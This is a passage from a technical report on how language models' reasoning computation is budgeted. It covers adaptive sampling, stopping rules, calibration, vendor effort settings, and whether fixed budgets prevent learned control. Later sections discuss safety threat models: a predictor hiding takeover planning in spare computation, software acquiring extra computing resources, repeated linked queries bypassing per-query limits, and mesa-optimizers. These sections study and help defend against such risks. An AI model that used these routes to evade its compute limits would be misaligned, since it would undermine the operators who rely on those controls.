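| One adaptive run | 47.2% | 74.2% |
| Ten adaptive runs, verifier chooses | 65.4% | 81.4% |

The verifier adds less than one point to direct answers, while adaptive runs and the verifier together add 10 to 22, but the researchers' tests of 36 fixed setups with Qwen lead to a different conclusion about these gains. Five ordinary step-by-step runs, with no adaptive choices, also scored 81.4%. All six of the simplest step-by-step setups with five or ten runs scored 81.2% or 81.4%, so this wasn't one lucky configuration. These scores are hard to reconcile with the 72.0% for ten direct answers in the main comparison.

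The five-run setup used 5.9 trillion arithmetic operations per problem. Bilal and colleagues argue that their system is efficient by comparing it with a fixed setup that used 131 trillion, 22 times as many, for the same 81.4%. The adaptive system always makes ten runs and adds planning and selection calls to each, so it probably used more computation than the five-run setup. On this evidence, the gain on MATH-500 came from making several attempts and having a verifier choose among them, and adaptive allocation did not measurably add to it.

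On AIME24, a harder set of 30 problems, the adaptive system scored 13.3% and the best fixed setup 10.0%, a difference of one problem. The verifier was also less reliable on the hardest MATH-500 questions. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* cites theoretical results that support the verifier's importance. When a verifier chooses the answer, the number of samples needed grows only with the inverse of the gap between answers, rather than with the inverse square as it does under voting. However, a forecaster has no comparable verifier.

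### Controlling the length of reasoning

The other budget is the number of tokens a model writes before it answers. In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing, in which a program outside the model controls this number. The program ends the reasoning at a set limit and makes the model answer. To lengthen the reasoning, it blocks the model's attempt to finish and adds a word such as "Wait". Sukthanker and Cameron's rule, which made models start their answers 512 tokens before the overall limit, is an example of budget forcing.

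A hard token limit can make most of a model's responses invalid if the model isn't forced to answer before reaching it. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), 88.8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's responses were invalid under a limit of 2,000 tokens because the model used them all on reasoning and returned nothing. With a larger limit, every response was valid.

Models don't reliably keep to a length requested in the prompt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024, while its accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed. Length matters more on harder questions. In *Mid-Think* (2026), which controlled Qwen3-14B's reasoning from outside the model, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 86.3% with an average output of 899 tokens to 92.8% with 2,853 and 94.4% with 4,904.

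Training can make a model follow a stated length more closely. L1, a 2025 method by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck, puts a target length in the prompt and uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and penalize departures from the target. An operator can then choose the length, but not how the model uses it. *CODA* (2026) instead trains the model to write less on easy questions and more on hard ones, without a target length.

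A length penalty can also remove reasoning that some questions need. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) trained models to give probabilities for decisions, with and without a penalty for reasoning beyond 512 tokens. The penalty cut average length from 1,186 to 511 tokens and left accuracy on ordinary decisions at about 74.5%, but accuracy on decisions that needed a lot of computation fell from 61.7% to 52.9%. An average over mostly easy questions would hide this conflict between a ponder cost and accuracy.

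### Stopping when the answer looks settled

A program can check partway through a model's reasoning whether the model already has an answer. Ding, Yang and Liu (2026), in *ThinkJev*, did this on 8,359 multiple-choice decisions, ranging from sorting customer requests to date arithmetic. They cut each piece of reasoning at several points and read the probabilities that Qwen3.5-27B gave the options. They could therefore see from one piece of reasoning what the model would have answered under each length limit.

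| Maximum reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8% |
| 256 | 62.7% |
| 512 | 68.9% |
| 1,024 | 77.4% |
| 2,048 | 81.4% |
| 4,096 | 82.7% |

Under the written rule, the model first answers immediately and stops if its confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise it reasons until its confidence reaches the same threshold at one of the checkpoints. The rule scored 81.6% with an average of 1,344 tokens, 72% of the 1,856 the model used under the largest cap.

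A well-chosen cap on reasoning length does nearly as well as the adaptive rule. About 19% of the reasoning ran to the 4,096-token cap. Lowering the cap to 2,048 would halve the length of those cases, which alone would bring the average down to 1,467 tokens or fewer. Accuracy at the lower cap is 81.4%. The adaptive rule is 0.2 points more accurate and uses at most 123 fewer tokens per question. The capped model still chooses its own length below the limit, so this result doesn't show how well a model would do if it always had to write exactly 2,048 tokens.

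Better training can also reduce the number of tokens a stopping rule saves. The newer Qwen3.8-27B reached 81.8% accuracy with an average of 722 tokens, and the same rule saved 15% of them while lowering accuracy by one point.

### Letting the model ration a shared budget

Learned control over reasoning length does not extend well to several questions at once. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models sets of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with one token limit for the whole set. Each question was worth a stated number of points, and the models could skip questions or answer them in any order.

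The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and used fewer tokens on later ones. The rank correlation between a question's position and the tokens it received was −0.17 with 5 questions and −0.48 with 20. The rank correlation between a question's points and its tokens was close to zero with 5 questions and only 0.11 with 20. With 20 questions, the five locally run models made a serious attempt at 40% of them on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash at 23%. Telling the models to plan spread their effort more evenly but didn't direct it to the questions worth more points.

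An operator with a shared budget would therefore do better to use a program to divide it. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes one such method, BlendASC, which gives more samples to the questions with the most uncertain votes.

### When longer reasoning hurts

In Ding and colleagues' test, reasoning corrected 1,971 wrong answers and turned 260 right answers into wrong ones. On routine decisions, such as sorting customer requests, it corrected 183 and spoiled 99, which means much of the extra computation there did little to improve accuracy. The researchers sampled only one piece of reasoning per decision, and another sample might have spoiled different answers.

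*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates reasoning that is merely too long from reasoning that makes the answer worse. Cutting either kind saves computation, but cutting the second also raises accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks when models abandon a correct answer as their budget grows, and finds that some models keep the correct answer for longer than others. A fixed limit that prevents these reversals also cuts off some useful reasoning. Stopping once the model is confident could in principle avoid this loss, but it would also stop a model that was confident in a wrong answer.

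### Calibration

A predictor's probabilities matter as much as its accuracy. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the statements it gives a probability of 0.7 are true.

Ding and colleagues found that the model's raw confidence grew faster than its accuracy as it reasoned for longer. They corrected this by dividing the model's raw scores by a number, called a temperature, before converting them to probabilities. The best temperature rose from 1.61 with no reasoning to 4.07 after the full reasoning, so a single temperature would not have worked for every length. With a separate temperature for each checkpoint, the average calibration error stayed between 1.7 and 3.6 percentage points.

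This gives a fixed budget a practical advantage, because engineers can fit one correction and keep it. With variable lengths, they need a correction that depends on where the reasoning stopped. A stopping rule that uses confidence also needs these corrections, or it will accept long reasoning too readily.

The evidence on whether more reasoning improves forecasts is mixed:

- In *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events, GPT-5.5's probabilities improved with reasoning effort up to a high setting and then levelled off. Without reasoning they were extremely poor, even though its accuracy suffered less.
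- *QuantSightBench* (2026) asked for numerical ranges. The share of outcomes inside Claude Opus 4.5's ranges rose from about 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1 barely improved.
- *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* found no overall trend between effort and the quality of probability estimates. The choice of model mattered more.
- *OpenEstimate* (2025) found that changing inference settings made no important difference to accuracy or calibration.

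These studies mostly varied an effort setting and let the model determine how long to reason at each setting, so they don't test a strictly fixed number of tokens. They suggest that some reasoning can help a lot, but that the benefit of more reasoning is uncertain.

Hiremath and Hiremath argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) that long reasoning makes models overconfident, but their results don't support this. On 47 trick questions, Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error fell from 10.4 points with light reasoning to 1.5 with heavy reasoning. They also report that its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 25 points at every budget. These results are inconsistent, because calibration error, as they define it, can't be smaller than that gap.

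Training or a better scaffold can reduce the need for long reasoning. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) trained models to judge hypotheses from evidence. Before training, Qwen3 did better when it reasoned first, but after training, the version that answered directly did slightly better than the one that reasoned. This supports Bengio and colleagues' plan to move most of the computation into training, though the trained model's ability to rank hypotheses didn't carry over to new fields.

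*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) used a scaffold that breaks a forecast into explicit factors. On 90 prediction-market questions, the scaffold's forecasts stayed fairly stable when GPT-5.4 reasoned less, while forecasts from a less structured method got much worse.

### Written and trained rules on the same questions

Yang and colleagues tested three ways of deciding whether to hold a vote: a written test of the model's confidence in its first answer, a logistic regression with twelve inputs, and a small neural network. The neural network did no better than the simpler methods. Their chosen settings used 36–79% less computation than always voting and kept about 98% of its accuracy, but the uncertainty was wide enough that the true share kept could be below 80%.

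Ding and colleagues compared several ways of deciding which questions need reasoning. They scored each from 0, for choosing at random, to 1, for reasoning only where it turns a wrong answer into a right one. The results for Qwen3.5-27B were:

| How the system decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Asking the model whether it can decide at a glance | 0.49 |
| Written test of the model's confidence | 0.44 |
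| Trained predictor using the model's internal state | 0.40 |
| Trained predictor using the question's wording | 0.32 |

The written test beat both trained predictors on this model. On the other three models, the predictor using the internal state tied with the written test twice and lost to it once. Asking the model did better than the written test on three of the four models and tied with it on the fourth. Asking requires no extra training, but it lets the model directly influence how much it computes, which a designer choosing a fixed budget may be trying to avoid.

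Even the best method captured less than half of the possible benefit. Low confidence shows that an answer may be wrong, but not that reasoning will fix it. On chess puzzles, the written test sent 97.8% of positions for further reasoning, which raised accuracy only from 40.4% to 45.8%. Ding and colleagues suggest training a predictor to estimate how much reasoning would help, as Damani and colleagues did for additional samples. This would require answering every training question both with and without reasoning, and the programming results show how harmful the predictor's mistakes could be.

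## How deployed language models set their budgets

The leading commercial language models of late 2026 all determine their own reasoning length. Customers can influence it with a coarse effort setting and cap the total output, but no leading developer documents a setting that makes its newest model use a fixed amount of computation on every query. Google and Anthropic used to let customers specify a number of reasoning tokens. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Google began to discourage that option and Anthropic withdrew it from its new models.

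### Effort levels

The developers' guides describe similar controls:

- Claude Fable 5.2 has five effort levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max), and high is the default. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the model judges each request and determines whether to reason and how much.
- GPT-6.2 Astra also takes an effort level, and customers can't switch its reasoning off. OpenAI describes the level as guidance and says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks at every level. A separate "pro" mode on GPT-6 models does more work on each query and charges for it.
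- Gemini 4 Argon has three levels (low, medium and high), with medium as the default. Google Cloud's *Thinking* warns that the model may answer some requests without any reasoning, whatever the setting.

Anthropic's *Effort* describes an effort level as a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget. The same level can also lead to different amounts of computation on different models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasons a different amount at a given level than Sonnet 5 did, so Anthropic tells customers to test the levels again. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort, while earlier Opus models defaulted to high, so customers who had never set a level dropped one level when they upgraded.

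Customers can change the level during a conversation, so a scaffold could set it with a written rule, such as high for medical questions and low for all others. The model would still determine how many tokens to write at that level.

All these settings affect how much the model writes. A looped model could also vary the computation for each token, and such models have started to reach the market. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, reported on 20 November that Thinking Machines had released Inkling 2 Mini, a looped model with open weights.

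### Routers

A router selects the model that will answer a query. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router sent each query to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI said that it kept training the router on live signals, including when users switched models by hand. The router therefore learns to allocate compute before a model starts answering. Its training uses the kind of data that consequence-invariant training excludes, because users' reactions to released answers affect later routing decisions.

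Developers who build on OpenAI's models choose a model in each request. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists four, from the expensive Astra to the cheap Luna. A developer could write a rule that sends short factual questions to Luna and everything else to Astra, which would adapt computation to the query without a trained router.

### From token budgets to effort levels

In 2025, customers could give Gemini 2.5 Pro a reasoning budget of between 128 and 32,768 tokens. If they didn't, the model set its own, up to 8,192 tokens. Google replaced this control with a set of levels when it released Gemini 3. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) presented the levels as a simplification and described them as relative guidelines that don't guarantee a token count. Gemini 3 models still accept a token budget so that old software keeps working, but Google's *Gemini thinking* warns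 that using one with Gemini 3 Pro may cause "unexpected performance".

Anthropic went further by phasing out token budgets set by customers. In January 2026, AWS's *Extended thinking* (2026), a guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, still told them to set a token budget whenever they turned reasoning on. Claude Opus 4.6 introduced a mode in which the model decides how much to reason in February, according to Knowledge Space's *Claude Adaptive Thinking & Effort Control*, a set of unsigned notes. Anthropic still accepted token budgets on that model but advised customers to stop using them. Opus 4.7, which the blogger baeseokjae (2026) dates to 16 April, and later Claude models return an error if a request contains a token budget. On Fable 5 and 5.1, customers also can't turn reasoning off, according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*.

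OpenAI seems to have had fewer token-budget settings to withdraw. Blackbox AI, which sells access to many companies' models, lists OpenAI's reasoning models from o1 onwards as taking an effort level, and Gemini and Claude as taking a number of tokens.

The old token budgets did not fix the amount of reasoning, though. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the number as a target that the model might stop well short of, and Google warned that Gemini could overshoot or undershoot its budget. The main practical change for Claude is on easy requests, where it may now skip reasoning altogether; with a token budget, it reasoned on every request. Developers therefore replaced a numerical target with a vaguer one, which is not evidence that enforced fixed budgets had failed.

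### Enforced and announced limits

A program outside the model can count tokens and stop the model when the count reaches a set limit, or the provider can tell the model the limit and rely on training to keep the model within it. Current products use both methods.

| Setting | What it limits | What holds the model to it | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit (Claude, GPT and Gemini) | Tokens in one response | The provider's servers | The response breaks off |
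| Session budget (Claude agents) | Spending at list prices | The provider's servers | The session pauses |
| Task budget (Claude) | Tokens in a whole task | The model's training | The model should wrap up, but may overrun |
| Effort level (Claude, GPT and Gemini) | No set quantity | The model's training | There is no limit to reach |

Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the output limit as a hard cutoff that does not change how the model allocates its reasoning. The model can therefore run out of tokens partway through and return nothing, and the customer still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI advises new customers to leave at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. Google recommends lowering the effort level instead of setting a small output limit. A predictor could avoid the problem with budget forcing.

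An enforced limit can preserve the work already done. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a spending cap for Claude agents. When spending reaches the cap, the platform pauses the session with its files and conversation intact, and the operator can raise the cap to let the agent continue.

Task budgets rely on the model instead. Anthropic's *Task budgets* illustrates them with an agent that checks a piece of software for security problems:

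1. The operator sets a budget of 100,000 tokens. The server shows the model a countdown of how many remain.
2. The model uses 5,000 tokens to reason and issue a command, leaving about 95,000.
3. The command returns 2,800 tokens of results. The model writes another 4,000, leaving about 88,200.
4. A second command returns 1,200 tokens, and the model writes a 6,000-token report. It finishes with about 81,000 left.

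The model stopped on its own after 19,000 tokens, and the task budget would not have forced it to stop at 100,000. Anthropic calls the budget advisory and says the model may exceed it to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt. The minimum budget is 20,000 tokens, so the feature is of little use for limiting short answers.

### How an announced budget becomes an input

The program that runs the model stops at an enforced limit, whatever the model has computed by then. An announced limit is part of the model's input, so the trained weights determine its effect.

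The server also writes Claude's effort level into the prompt, as a test of Anthropic's storage system illustrates. The system keeps a processed copy of a prompt and reuses it if the next request begins with the same text. In the test, a second request reused 3,546 stored tokens. The third request lowered the effort from medium to low and reused none of them, because the new effort level changed the prompt's text so that it no longer matched the stored copy.

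The operator's setting therefore influences the model's metalevel control but doesn't replace it. In Russell and Wefald's terms, a low effort level is like a high cost for each computation. The operator indicates that cost, but the model estimates the benefit of further reasoning and determines when to stop.

How closely the model follows the setting depends on training. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 kept to its effort levels more strictly than Opus 4.6. Adding "Please think hard before responding" to the prompt also encourages Claude to reason, while asking it to answer directly discourages reasoning, though not reliably on Claude Haiku 5.5. If a customer's instructions can change the amount of computation, a user's wording or a quoted document might too. An operator who needs a dependable limit has to enforce it outside the model, and should leave it out of the prompt if the model shouldn't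 plan around it.

A hard cap still lets the model stop early, so a fixed budget would also need an enforced minimum. The effort settings don't provide one, since Anthropic says that no level guarantees any reasoning on a given request.

### Open-weight models

Customers of a closed model can use only the controls its provider offers, but people who run an open-weight model can write the surrounding program themselves and enforce any budget they like. For example, they could cut off an Alibaba Qwen model's reasoning at a set length, as Ding and colleagues did in their tests.

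Hosting companies also offer ready-made controls. Blackbox AI lets customers set a maximum number of reasoning tokens on some Qwen models. Doubleword's guide, *Reasoning effort*, describes effort levels instead and explains that the service rejects requests for levels the model doesn't support. Other open-weight developers have also adopted effort levels. For example, Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the manual for a programming library, lists an effort setting for DeepSeek and notes that DeepSeek reasons by default.

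### What extra effort costs

In tests published on 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 through its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, at all five effort levels. The model scored 58 at low effort, using 13.1 million output tokens, and 66 at max effort, using about eleven times as many (143.7 million). Going from xhigh to max effort raised the score by only one point, from 65 to 66, but increased the cost per task by 38%, from $2.72 to $3.76.

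Low effort can greatly reduce quality. In Artificial Analysis's July tests, reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 had an Elo rating of 1223 at low effort and 1470 at medium. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the medium setting would win about 81% of direct comparisons with the low one. On AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis benchmark, Opus 5 cost $10.41 per task at high effort, $14.26 at xhigh and $17.79 at max.

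Anthropic similarly advises that, for the newer Fable 5.2, high effort already gives most of the improvement and max effort often adds only a little. For Opus 4.7, it warned that max effort could cause overthinking on some tasks with structured output. Returning a probability is such a task, so a predictor might not benefit from the highest setting.

These tests, like the forecasting studies that varied effort, let the model set its own reasoning length at every effort level, so they don't show how much adaptive allocation helps.

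Dollar costs also depend on pricing decisions. Anthropic had cut its price for rereading stored text, which made Fable 5.1 cheaper to use without changing the computation. Artificial Analysis estimated that without the cut, the model would have cost about $5.16 per task at max effort instead of $3.76.

### Why developers let the model choose

Anthropic gives two reasons for letting the model choose how much to reason. Many customers send a mix of trivial and complex requests, and agents on long tasks need different amounts of reasoning at different steps. Anthropic says token budgets are still useful where customers need predictable response times or precise control over costs. Google said the advantage of levels is simplicity. Neither company published a comparison of the accuracy of fixed and model-chosen reasoning on the same model to support the change.

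The first reason also applies to a predictor, which would receive both easy and hard queries. The argument about long tasks is less relevant, because the scaffold would carry out the steps and the predictor would only answer separate questions. Google's warning about token budgets on Gemini 3 Pro may not apply either. A model trained with effort levels could handle a token budget badly, just as Salla and Stepputtis's networks did worse when a written stopping rule replaced the halting unit they had trained with. Training a predictor with a fixed budget from the start might avoid this.

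Developers have a commercial reason to let models choose how much to reason, even where this doesn't improve accuracy. Customers pay for reasoning tokens and wait while the model produces them. Anthropic also tells Claude app subscribers that they reach their usage limits sooner at higher effort. These customers benefit when a model skips reasoning on easy requests, as long as the answers stay as good.

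The move away from token budgets fits Branwen's prediction that competition would push developers towards learned control. But the products that made this move are sold largely for coding and other agent work, where a task can involve hundreds of model calls. The operator of a predictor might accept a higher bill for a predictable amount of computation, and no developer has published evidence that this would make the predictor too inaccurate to use.

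## The argument that a fixed budget moves control into the forward pass

Using the same amount of computation on every query makes an operator's costs predictable, but the model may still control its own computation. For every network with learned halting and a cap of K steps, there is another network that always runs K steps and gives the same answers as the first. Training could therefore produce a fixed-budget network that determines, partway through the pass, when its answer should stop changing, though this doesn't show that training does produce such networks.

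### A halting network that never halts

The proof is a construction. Start with a looped network in which each step adds an update F(z) to the internal state z. As in *Learning When to Think*, the network stops at the first step where its halting number exceeds 0.5, or after K steps. Then change it as follows:

1. Add one number to the state, a flag f that starts at 0.
2. Set the flag to 1 after the first step at which the halting number exceeds 0.5, and leave it at 1 from then on.
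3. Multiply each update by 1 − f, so that the new state is z + (1 − f) × F(z).
4. Always run K steps, and read the answer from the final state.

Both networks hold the same state until the flag changes. After that, the modified network adds zero at every remaining step, so it finishes with the state the original network answers from. If the flag never changes, both networks make the same updates for all K steps. Their answers therefore match in both cases.

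Suppose K is 8, and the two queries are the statements about prime numbers from the start. With invented numbers, the modified network would run like this:

| Step | 17: halting number | Flag | Answer | 1,000,009: halting number | Flag | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | – | 1 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | – | 1 | 0.99 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.15 |
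| 5 | – | 1 | 0.99 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 6–8 | – | 1 | 0.99 | – | 1 | 0.02 |

The original network would take two steps on the first query and five on the second, seven in all. The modified network takes sixteen steps across the two queries, nine of which change nothing.

Multiplying by 1 − f needs no special component. Many networks are built from units that compute a weighted sum and replace negative results with zero. If u is the update and M is a number larger than any update, two such units can compute max(0, u − Mf) − max(0, −u − Mf). This equals u when the flag is 0, and 0 when the flag is 1. A plain network with 40 different layers could do the same, so a designer can't exclude the mechanism by leaving out the halting unit. In networks with a separate output layer for each step, like Salla and Stepputtis's, the flag has to freeze the answer instead of the state.

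Published networks already come close to this. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) gave each position in a text its own halting unit. Once a position halts, the network copies its state forward until every position has halted or the loop reaches its maximum. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) describes the standard strategy as running every layer up to the limit and using the halting probabilities to weight each layer's result. Salla and Stepputtis also compute all eight steps for every decision during training, and use the halting probabilities to choose which step's action to take.

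The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training must also favor them. It can do so because they improve accuracy, since extra steps sometimes spoil a right answer, as Li and colleagues found with silent updates. Dehghani and colleagues tested their network on LAMBADA, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage. Its perplexity on the development set, a measure of how badly it predicts, was 279 with a fixed six steps and 134 with halting. Halting a position mostly saved no time, because the loop kept running for the others, so the benefit did not depend on saving computation. But the halting version could also take more than six steps, which may explain some of the improvement.

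### What a fixed budget does change

With a fixed budget, the total computation is known in advance, whatever the network has learned. Even a cap alone gives a strong guarantee of this kind. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proves that its loop of drafting and criticism ends within a set number of rounds for any sequence of drafts, including an adversarial one. The program counts the rounds and stops at the limit, and no signal from the models can disable that check. The theorem does not guarantee that the drafts have settled by the time the loop ends.

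A fixed budget also makes running time independent of the query, so it no longer matters that the 2026 definition of a Predictor leaves out running time.

A fixed budget also makes a ponder cost pointless, since every query takes the same number of steps. The network can still learn to freeze its answer when further updates would make it worse, but training doesn't reward it for finishing early.

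The tradeoff is that the frozen network is harder to audit. A halting network's step count is recorded, so anyone can check whether it took more steps on hard questions. The frozen network takes eight steps on every question. To learn when it reached an answer, an auditor would have to find the flag among thousands of unlabelled numbers, or read out an answer after every step and see when it stops changing.

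### Amount and selection

A fixed budget sets how many computations a network performs, but not which ones. Suppose a network can choose among four operations at each step. With up to eight steps, it has 87,380 possible sequences of operations. Requiring exactly eight steps leaves 65,536, or three quarters of them. If one of the four operations does nothing, the network can still carry out any shorter sequence by using that operation for the remaining steps.

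Some language models are designed to fix the amount of computation and learn which tokens receive it. In *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024), each block of layers processes a set number of tokens, such as half of those in the text, and the rest skip the block. A small trained router scores the tokens, and the highest-scoring ones go through. For a text of ten tokens, the router can choose five in 252 ways at each block, and every choice uses the same amount of computation.

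In *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026), the operator sets a budget for each request and trained routing allocates it among tokens. With a budget of 60%, one response from a 32-layer Llama model used an average of 19.6 layers per token, close to the 19.2 requested. Individual tokens used between 2 and 31 layers, with harder-to-predict tokens receiving more on average. The operator controlled the total to within about one percentage point but had no direct say in how the model distributed it.

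Whether a budget is fixed also depends on what the designer counts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes LongCat-Flash, in which a router assigns each token to a fixed number of small sub-networks called experts. Some of these experts return their input unchanged, so the amount of arithmetic varies by token even though the number of experts is the same.

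A network with no router can still select which intermediate results affect its answer, even though it performs the same multiplications on every input and so can't save any computation. In the frozen network, for example, the last six steps have no effect on the answer for the number 17, but three of them affect it for 1,000,009.

### Where control can reappear

The table lists four places where learned control can survive a fixed budget.

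| Place | What the budget settles | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the pass | Number of layers or steps | Which intermediate results affect the answer |
| Sampling | Number of samples | What each sample is about, such as the statements an Explainer proposes |
| Outputs that a program reads | Computation per call | How many calls the program makes |
| Repeated questions | Computation per question | How often an operator or scaffold asks again |

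Attention, which lets a network draw more on some parts of its input than on others, is the most familiar example of selection inside the forward pass. Almost every current language model uses it, so a designer who wanted to exclude all such selection would have to give up the standard architecture.

The third place is easy to overlook when the stopping rule is written by hand. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) studies a program that refines a plan until the cost that a learned model assigns to its best candidates stops falling. The rule is not trained and does not estimate difficulty, but the program uses more computation on some problems than on others because the model's costs keep falling for longer. It continues even when lowering the cost further makes the plan worse at its task.

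A Predictor could affect its scaffold in the same way. If the scaffold samples until the average settles, answers that vary more lead to more samples. If the designers trained the Predictor inside this loop and rewarded the accuracy of the final average, they would favour a network whose answers vary most on the queries that benefit from more sampling, and the network would thereby learn to allocate compute through the scaffold. Training the Predictor separately on fixed data removes this incentive, although its outputs would still influence the number of calls.

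Repeated queries can bypass a per-query limit. The Scientist AI Predictor keeps no memory between queries, but Bengio and colleagues note that feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query would turn it into an agent. A limit of eight steps per query allows eighty steps over ten linked queries, with the earlier answers serving as memory.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen quotes a passage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines software that plans its own search for a solution, including how to use its computing resources, so as to succeed "within the allotted time". The software plans around the time limit, and one possible plan begins by acquiring more computing resources. A predictor with an enforced budget could not do that inside a pass. It could do so only in the ways listed in the last two rows of the table, so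 a designer who fixes the budget should also limit the number of calls.

### Telling metalevel control from dependence on the input

All useful networks do different things with different inputs, so a varying computation is not enough to establish metalevel control. Following Russell and Wefald's account, the term should apply only if the network estimates what a further computation is worth and acts on the estimate. That suggests three tests:

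- **Estimate.** Some internal quantity predicts how much the next computation would improve the answer, and does so better than surface cues such as the length of the query.
- **Cause.** Changing that quantity, while leaving everything else alone, changes what the network computes next.
- **Transfer.** Both results hold for unfamiliar queries in which the usual cues mislead, such as short hard ones and long easy ones.

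The halting number in the frozen network passes the causal test, because lowering it from 0.9 to 0.1 at step two makes the network keep updating its answer about 17. It might still fail the other tests. If the network had only learned to freeze after two steps for any number below 100, its stopping point would depend on its input, but it wouldn't be estimating the value of anything.

The networks in *Learning When to Think* predict the eventual reward after every refinement step. These predictions don't affect when a trained network stops, though the rise from one to the next resembles an estimate of the extra step's value. Salla and Stepputtis prove that replacing the predictions with arbitrary numbers would leave every stopping decision unchanged, because the halting unit reads the internal state, not the predictions.

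The rise can also misestimate the value of another step. Suppose stopping after one step always earns a reward of 0, stopping after two always earns 1, and the network does each half the time during training. The training target at both steps is the reward the network received, so both predictions settle at 0.5. The second step then appears to add nothing, even though it raises the reward by 1. A researcher who found these predictions inside a network could mistake them for the basis of the network's decisions.

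Cutting computation short is a useful but weaker test. When Salla and Stepputtis matched the amount of computation removed, cutting their network's longest decisions did more damage than random cuts on seven tasks, including the text task RTE, and about as much damage on four others. On those seven, the network was putting steps where they mattered, but the experiment can't show whether it did so using an internal estimate of their value.

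Outputs alone can't settle the matter, because the halting network, its frozen counterpart and an enormous table of stored answers could all respond identically to every query. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) makes the same point about optimizers, which it defines as systems that search through options for those that score well on an internally represented objective. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends only on its internal algorithm. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search.

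### Whether scarce computation discourages hidden planning

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave a reason to expect that limited computation makes a predictor safer. They were answering the worry that a theory could fit the data and also contain a hidden agenda. Such a theory would need a longer description, and each extra bit halves its prior probability. The inference network also never has enough computation to answer everything well, so working out a long-term plan for a takeover would make its predictions worse elsewhere. Training would then favour a network that didn't plan. Bengio and colleagues add that this threat needs more research.

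The argument about accuracy assumes a tight budget, but a tight budget also makes it more useful to choose well what to compute. Suppose one of ten possible checks would settle a query, and the network can run only a few. It can pick checks arbitrarily, or it can use one check's worth of computation to narrow the ten down to four.

| Room for | Chance of settling the query, blind | Chance after narrowing first |
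|---|---|---|
| 1 check | 10% | 0% |
| 2 checks | 20% | 25% |
| 3 checks | 30% | 50% |
| 5 checks | 50% | 100% |
| 10 checks | 100% | 100% |

Selecting which checks to run is useless when the network can run all of them, and it isn't worthwhile when there is room for only one. In between, it can double the success rate. Scarce compute would therefore encourage metalevel control over most of this range, even though it discourages hidden planning. Metalevel control differs from hidden planning because choosing checks well requires no goal in the outside world, but scarcity still might not keep the network simple in the way a designer hoped.

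A generous fixed budget has the opposite problem. In the earlier example where one input in ten needed eight steps, a fixed budget of eight leaves an average of 6.3 steps, or 79% of the computation, unneeded. Planning during those steps would not reduce accuracy on the easy queries. A network with learned halting and a ponder cost has less spare computation.

Spare steps remove only part of the obstacle, because a planning mechanism would also take up weights that the network could use for prediction. Bengio and colleagues count the network's size and training time among the scarce resources. Nor would training produce a plan just because spare steps were available. However, a plan that ran only on a few rare queries would reduce accuracy only slightly, even under a tight budget, since the network would only have to recognise those queries when they came.

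The main safety result of the 2026 paper does not explicitly involve scarcity. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor by multiplying two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group with similar training loss, before training favours some over others. The second is the factor by which training could raise that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could raise it a thousandfold, the bound would be one in a million. They argue that both numbers are small, but they have not measured either for a real system. A run-time budget could affect both numbers, though neither requires one.

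### Search during training and search at run time

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimizer" for a network that runs its own search with its own objective. They ask when training would produce one, and their answer depends partly on whether it works better for training to search for good ready-made responses or to build a network that searches on each query.

In their simple model, training has P bits of optimization to spend, where each bit halves the remaining options. Building a network that can do x bits of its own search uses up f(x) of them. Training spreads the rest over N kinds of problem that have nothing in common, while the network can direct its whole search at the problem in front of it. Each problem therefore receives (P − f(x))/N + x bits. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 100x:

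| Run-time search (x) | Bits per problem, N = 10 | Bits per problem, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 4 | 64 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

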